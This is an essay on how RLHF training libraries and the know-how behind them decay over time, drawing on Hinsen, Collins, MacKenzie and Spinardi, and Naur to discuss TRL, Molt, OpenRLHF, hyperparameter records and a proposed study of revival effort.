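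Developers have the same choices as homeowners in an earthquake zone: accept a short life and rebuild after a collapse, repair the damage after each tremor, make the structure robust, or build on stable ground. Hinsen knows of no proven way to make a program robust against changes in its foundations, and most developers choose one of the first two. If a library's maintainers choose continuous repair, the scripts that depend on it have to be short-lived, because nobody maintains a script after its project ends. For example, OpenRLHF's maintainers were actively improving the library when they broke every launch script in version 0.10.2.

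Hinsen's account implies that a dormant training library, like an old script, will fail when a software layer beneath it changes, however well its developers wrote it. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it will still run. In another post, Hinsen asks why 40-year-old Fortran code is easier to run than ten-year-old Python, and suspects that growing complexity makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

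The usual response to Hinsen's warnings about software collapse is to pin exact dependency versions or use a container. The warnings apply mainly to people who do neither. In the forum thread *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, Hinsen explains that the argument was meant for computational scientists, who typically list dependencies with no version or with a range such as "2.3 or higher". A laboratory that stores a complete container avoids that risk, at least until it replaces its GPUs.

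The comparison with RLHF does not hold in the middle of the stack. Hinsen describes scientific infrastructure as software whose purpose stays the same for decades, so its developers could keep it stable if they chose to. PyTorch and vLLM have had to add new functions, such as accepting new weights in the middle of a run. A changed default can also be harder to notice than an earthquake, because it can damage a training run without stopping it.

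Hinsen passes on advice from Rich Hickey, the creator of the programming language Clojure, that developers should add new features but not remove or change existing ones. Following this rule would have helped TRL's users, because the maintainers would have kept the name `PPOTrainer` for the original class and given the replacement a new name.

### Collins and the laser builders

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design about eighteen months earlier. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that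 already had a working laser.

Some of the missing knowledge was so ordinary that nobody thought to write it down. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a laser that needed a short wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show distances, put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

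Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be shaped very precisely. A British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Similarly, OpenAI's 2019 code included a whitening step that the method turned out not to need.

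If RLHF resembles laser building, an outsider with the paper and code for ILQL will probably need help from someone who has trained a model with it. Help from someone who has only collected the documents would not be enough. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

However, a repository is more like a working laser than an article about one. A laboratory could not copy the Canadian machine down to the length of every wire, and one British group gave up after its apparently exact copy didn't work. Software users can verify that their copy is exact, then print any intermediate number and compare it with the original. The laser builders were also rivals, and they answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. Open-source developers publish far more, though companies that use their libraries may still keep data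 and experimental results private.

Copying code exactly preserves only the original setup. Most people who return to an old method want to use it on a newer model. Once they change the model, the copy is no longer exact, and they need to know which details of the original matter.

Collins leaves open whether better writing could have solved the problem. One later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before the outcome was known.

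### MacKenzie and Spinardi on nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have been uninvented if design work stops and no new generation learns it. A country that resumed the work would partly have to reinvent them.

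Their account for The Independent describes how badly physicists on the Manhattan Project misjudged the task. They expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

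Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and store, for example in computer files. A training library fits this definition. The know-how at risk is judgement about what the files mean. MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that after nuclear testing ended, designers who had never seen a full test would have to decide whether unavoidable changes to old weapons mattered. Someone updating RL4LMs faces a similar decision with much lower stakes. If NLPO's training curve looks different under a new version of PyTorch, only a person who remembers the old curves, or has a record of them, can say whether the difference matters.

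RLHF skills are far easier to recover than weapons-design skills, because anybody with a GPU can train a small model and learn from the failures, while weapons designers couldn't go back to full testing. People who use GRPO every day also practise much of what PPO requires. ILQL has fewer similar methods in current use, so the comparison with weapons design is more worrying in its case.

Weapons research also offers a possible counterexample. In the secret Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified material. They produced a design, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. This suggests that capable newcomers can rebuild the theory from public sources. It is weaker evidence that they can rebuild the craft, because the physicists didn't have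 to make the weapon's parts or get it to work.

### What RLHF code usually omits

The reason for a default is often missing even when its value is easy to find. Molt, a framework that grew out of OpenRLHF, discards answers when the trainer and the rollout engine assign them probabilities that differ too much. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold as 0.001 for one experiment but reports no results for other values. A user whose run discards half its answers can't tell whether to raise the threshold or look for a bug.

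Failed attempts usually leave little trace in finished code, but TRL's little-used `Judge` interface is still in the repository, where a newcomer could easily mistake it for a recommended feature. Hugging Face later concluded that releasing the individual judges without a common interface would have served users better.

Code also doesn't show what a healthy run looks like. In Molt's largest reinforcement learning test, a model with 753 billion parameters went through 28 updates and its reward stayed at about 0.56. Hu and colleagues present the run as a success because they were testing whether the trainer and the rollout engine assigned the same probabilities to each token, and the gap between them never rose above 0.0012. A newcomer might conclude from the flat reward that training had failed.

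For each preference example, a DPO trainer reads a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The same three fields could come from experts with detailed instructions or from hurried workers who chose the longer answer, and the trainer would treat them identically.

How people collect the data can change which settings work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful labellers prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on their choices learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. If labellers choose at random in a fifth of all comparisons, the better answer wins only $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of the time, and the gap shrinks to $\ln(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.52$. Unless the library rescales rewards, the same penalty for drift is then weighed against a reward gap about 31% smaller, and the policy will move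 less. Someone who copies the penalty from a repository but collects new data could get a noticeably different model.

### What developers can write down

Developers could record much of this if they chose to. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* does it for settings, with a comment beside most values that gives the source:

| Method | Clipping setting $\epsilon$ | Reference penalty $\beta$ | Source of the values |
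|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10 | 0.001 | The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a later model |
| GSPO | 0.0003 below, 0.0004 above | 0 | The GSPO paper and a GitHub comment |
| DAPO | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | 0 | The DAPO paper |
| INTELLECT-2 | 0.2 | 0.001 | The INTELLECT-2 paper |

The clipping settings vary widely, and the smallest are for GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of the token probability ratios in an answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a mean at the upper limit of 1.0004 means that the whole answer has become $1.0004^{1000} \approx 1.49$ times as probable. The lower limit corresponds to a factor of about 0.74. In ordinary GRPO, the same values would clip individual tokens whose probability had changed by a few hundredths of one per cent. The index includes the formula, so a reader can work this out.

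A list like this can also introduce mistakes. The original GRPO paper, *DeepSeekMath*, gives several hyperparameters, including a $\beta$ of 0.04 and 64 answers per question. A comment in the index states that the paper doesn't specify them, so the entry uses DeepSeek-R1's values of 0.001 and 16 instead. A researcher who used the entry to reproduce the 2024 experiment would set a penalty 40 times too weak.

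In the entry for DAPO, Hugging Face clearly states that TRL doesn't support dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's five components. Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they provide no training signal for GRPO. A run with the listed settings therefore tests most, but not all, of DAPO.

Reference curves can show a newcomer how much variation to expect. Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, and measured its accuracy every 50 updates. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 66.4%, and over the last 450 updates it moved between 63.7% and 66.8%. A user repeating the run could reasonably ignore a dip of two points late in training, but not one of ten. Since the curve comes from a single run, it doesn't show how much final accuracy would vary between random seeds.

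Developers can also turn their rules of thumb into code. Hugging Face complains that people still judge training by "vibes", and in March 2026 it announced plans for TRL to print specific warnings. One would advise a lower learning rate if the probability ratio often left the range from 0.8 to 1.2. That range is sensible for PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ but would be nearly useless for GSPO, whose ratios should stay much closer to 1, so the warnings would need to account for the algorithm.

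Random seeds and determinism settings help make a run repeatable. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1. PyTorch has a setting that makes it use deterministic operations, or report an error if an operation has no deterministic version, but this usually slows the run.

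These settings can't make an asynchronous run repeatable. Molt's trainer builds each batch from whichever groups of answers have finished, so a slow website or tool can change what the model learns from next. Molt also loads new weights while answers are in progress, so two versions of the policy may have written different parts of the same answer. Repeating such a run exactly would require a log of which answers entered each batch and when the weights changed. Molt already stores the probability of every token when the model chose it, which would be a useful part of that log.

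### Naur on understanding a program

All of these records can help somebody rerun a method, but changing it requires further understanding. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that this understanding is the main product of programming. He calls it a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program knows how each part relates to the outside world, why it has the form it does, and how best to adapt the program to a new demand.

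Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design notes, and access to the first group. In several major cases it still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though the program already had suitable facilities and the documentation discussed them at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

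Naur considers a program dead when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people still run it. trlX appears to be dead in this sense. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a theory from documentation alone, and advises a new team to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh. Starting over would probably take no more work than a revival, since building a theory to fit someone else's code is slow and frustrating.

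Third Bit's *Programming as Theory Building* (2016) considers these ideas directly relevant to most research software. In a well-known example from epidemiology, people urged Neil Ferguson in March 2020 to publish the code of a model that the British government had used to justify lockdowns. The model received some scientific criticism, but the loudest objections were to the quality of the programming, according to *Software in science is ubiquitous yet overlooked* (Hocquet, Wieber and colleagues, 2024). An outsider can easily spot untidy code, but judging whether a model of an epidemic makes sensible assumptions takes knowledge that isn't in the code.

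But "impossible" is too strong. Naur defines a theory as something nobody can fully express, which almost guarantees that nobody can recover it from a text. A new team may not need the original theory if it can build another that works. Naur admits that a revived theory may differ from the original, and warns that it may then conflict with parts of the program. Naur's evidence is also thin: the compiler and one industrial monitoring system. It includes no controlled experiments, though Naur criticises advocates of programming methods for not running them.

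The theory behind RLHF methods, unlike that of Naur's compiler, isn't confined to one team. Thousands of people can explain why DPO needs a reference model, and several libraries implement DPO. Naur's argument applies better to the code around the methods, such as the part of veRL that transfers weights between programs, which few people have reason to learn.

Naur's advice to discard the old program would also have hindered the team that rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code. The team wrote a new program, as he recommends, but found the problem with Adam only because the old one still ran.

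### TRL's duplication and Molt's small codebase

TRL and Molt have different designs for making code understandable to someone who didn't write it. TRL's developers deliberately copy code from one trainer to another, although most programmers learn to put shared code in one place. For example, Hugging Face prefers not to give DPO and KTO a common parent class because nobody knows whether the two methods will continue to resemble each other. The developers try to keep the copies as similar as possible, so that a reader who compares GRPO with RLOO sees mainly the real differences.

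Someone who wants to revive one method can therefore study its trainer without learning how the others work, and a change to DPO shouldn't break KTO. They may still have to understand Transformers, from which the trainers inherit a lot of behaviour. Copying code between trainers also adds maintenance work. In 2024, a contributor found that `DPOTrainer` ignored a setting for an auxiliary loss, and four other trainers needed the same repair.

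Molt's developers want people to read the whole program. All its reinforcement learning methods share one training loop, one training backend and one rollout engine. Contributors may add a helper function only if at least three parts of the program call it and it does something substantial. Hu and colleagues compared the amount of code with that of OpenRLHF, veRL and slime, another reinforcement learning library:

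| | OpenRLHF | Molt | slime | veRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Python used in reinforcement learning | 7,200 | 9,200 | 25,000 | 62,000 |
| Approximate length in tokens | 117,000 (calculated) | 150,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Rollout engines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Molt's code is 150,000 tokens long, which fits in the context window (the text a model can consider at once) of a current AI coding assistant. OpenRLHF's code is even shorter, but it can't split the computation of very large models in the same ways as Molt.

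The figures exclude external libraries, and Molt relies heavily on them. NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, which Molt uses for training, uses 1,451 lines just to define DeepSeek-V3. A researcher can ignore that code when changing the advantage calculation, but may have to read it, along with parts of vLLM, to find out why the trainer and vLLM give different results.

To show that Molt is easy to change, Hu and colleagues list five research ideas that developers added to it. GSPO took 34 new lines in two files, and the largest change took 294 lines in 13 files. These figures measure the size of the finished edit, which may have little to do with how long a newcomer would need to find where to make it. Naur's second group missed a suitable place for its extensions even though one existed. Two algorithm studies have used Molt, but Jian Hu is the first author of both and of the Molt paper, so they aren't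 evidence that newcomers find it easy to change.

TRL's claim has no better support. Hugging Face says that keeping duplicate code aligned makes it easier to read and maintain, but gives no measurements. Neither project reports a test with people new to the code.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking programmers who know reinforcement learning, but neither library, to add the same method to both. They could measure how long each person took and whether the result matched a reference implementation. Following Naur's example, the original developers could also judge whether the newcomers had used the existing structure or worked around it. Repeating the test with AI coding assistants would show whether reading all of Molt at once gives them an advantage over reading one TRL trainer.

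Both designs also leave out the history of decisions. A person could read all 9,200 lines of Molt in a few days and still not know why its developers chose a threshold of 0.001.

### Measuring code decay and lost know-how together

Code and know-how decay in different ways. Unmaintained code may work for two years and then suddenly fail when somebody installs a new version of PyTorch. Reinstalling the old version can fix it. People can preserve know-how indefinitely by practicing it, but it fades as they forget, change jobs or retire, and may disappear all at once if a company closes a team.

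Hours of work would give the two a common unit. Researchers could measure how long it takes to get a neglected method running again, with and without the old code, and with and without somebody who has used the method before. The results for a method that nobody has maintained for three years might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | With the old code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | 40 hours | 100 hours |
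| Newcomer | 160 hours | 400 hours |

In this example, the code saves a newcomer 240 hours, and experience saves someone who has the code 120 hours. If the code saved newcomers only 120 hours on methods neglected for six years, its value would have halved in three years. The researchers could estimate how fast know-how decays by comparing people who last used a method one, three and six years ago.

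All the revival attempts should take place in the same year and with the same tools, because AI agents are making repairs faster and a revival in 2026 isn't comparable with one in 2023. Researchers should record how many versions of PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM have come out since the last working run, because code in a container may age more slowly than the number of years implies. They would also need to record how much each person has practiced, since someone who last used PPO in 2022 but has trained models with GRPO every month since has forgotten less than someone who left the field.

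The study would also need a definition of success, such as a reference curve with an agreed tolerance, and a time limit so that abandoned attempts count as failures. The accounts of the 2019 and TL;DR reproductions don't report hours of work, so they can't be used to fill any cell of the table. ILQL, NLPO and SteerLM would be good candidates because newcomers couldn't switch to a maintained version in TRL. Recruiting people who used them is urgent because their memories are already several years old, whereas an archive can keep the old releases for decades.
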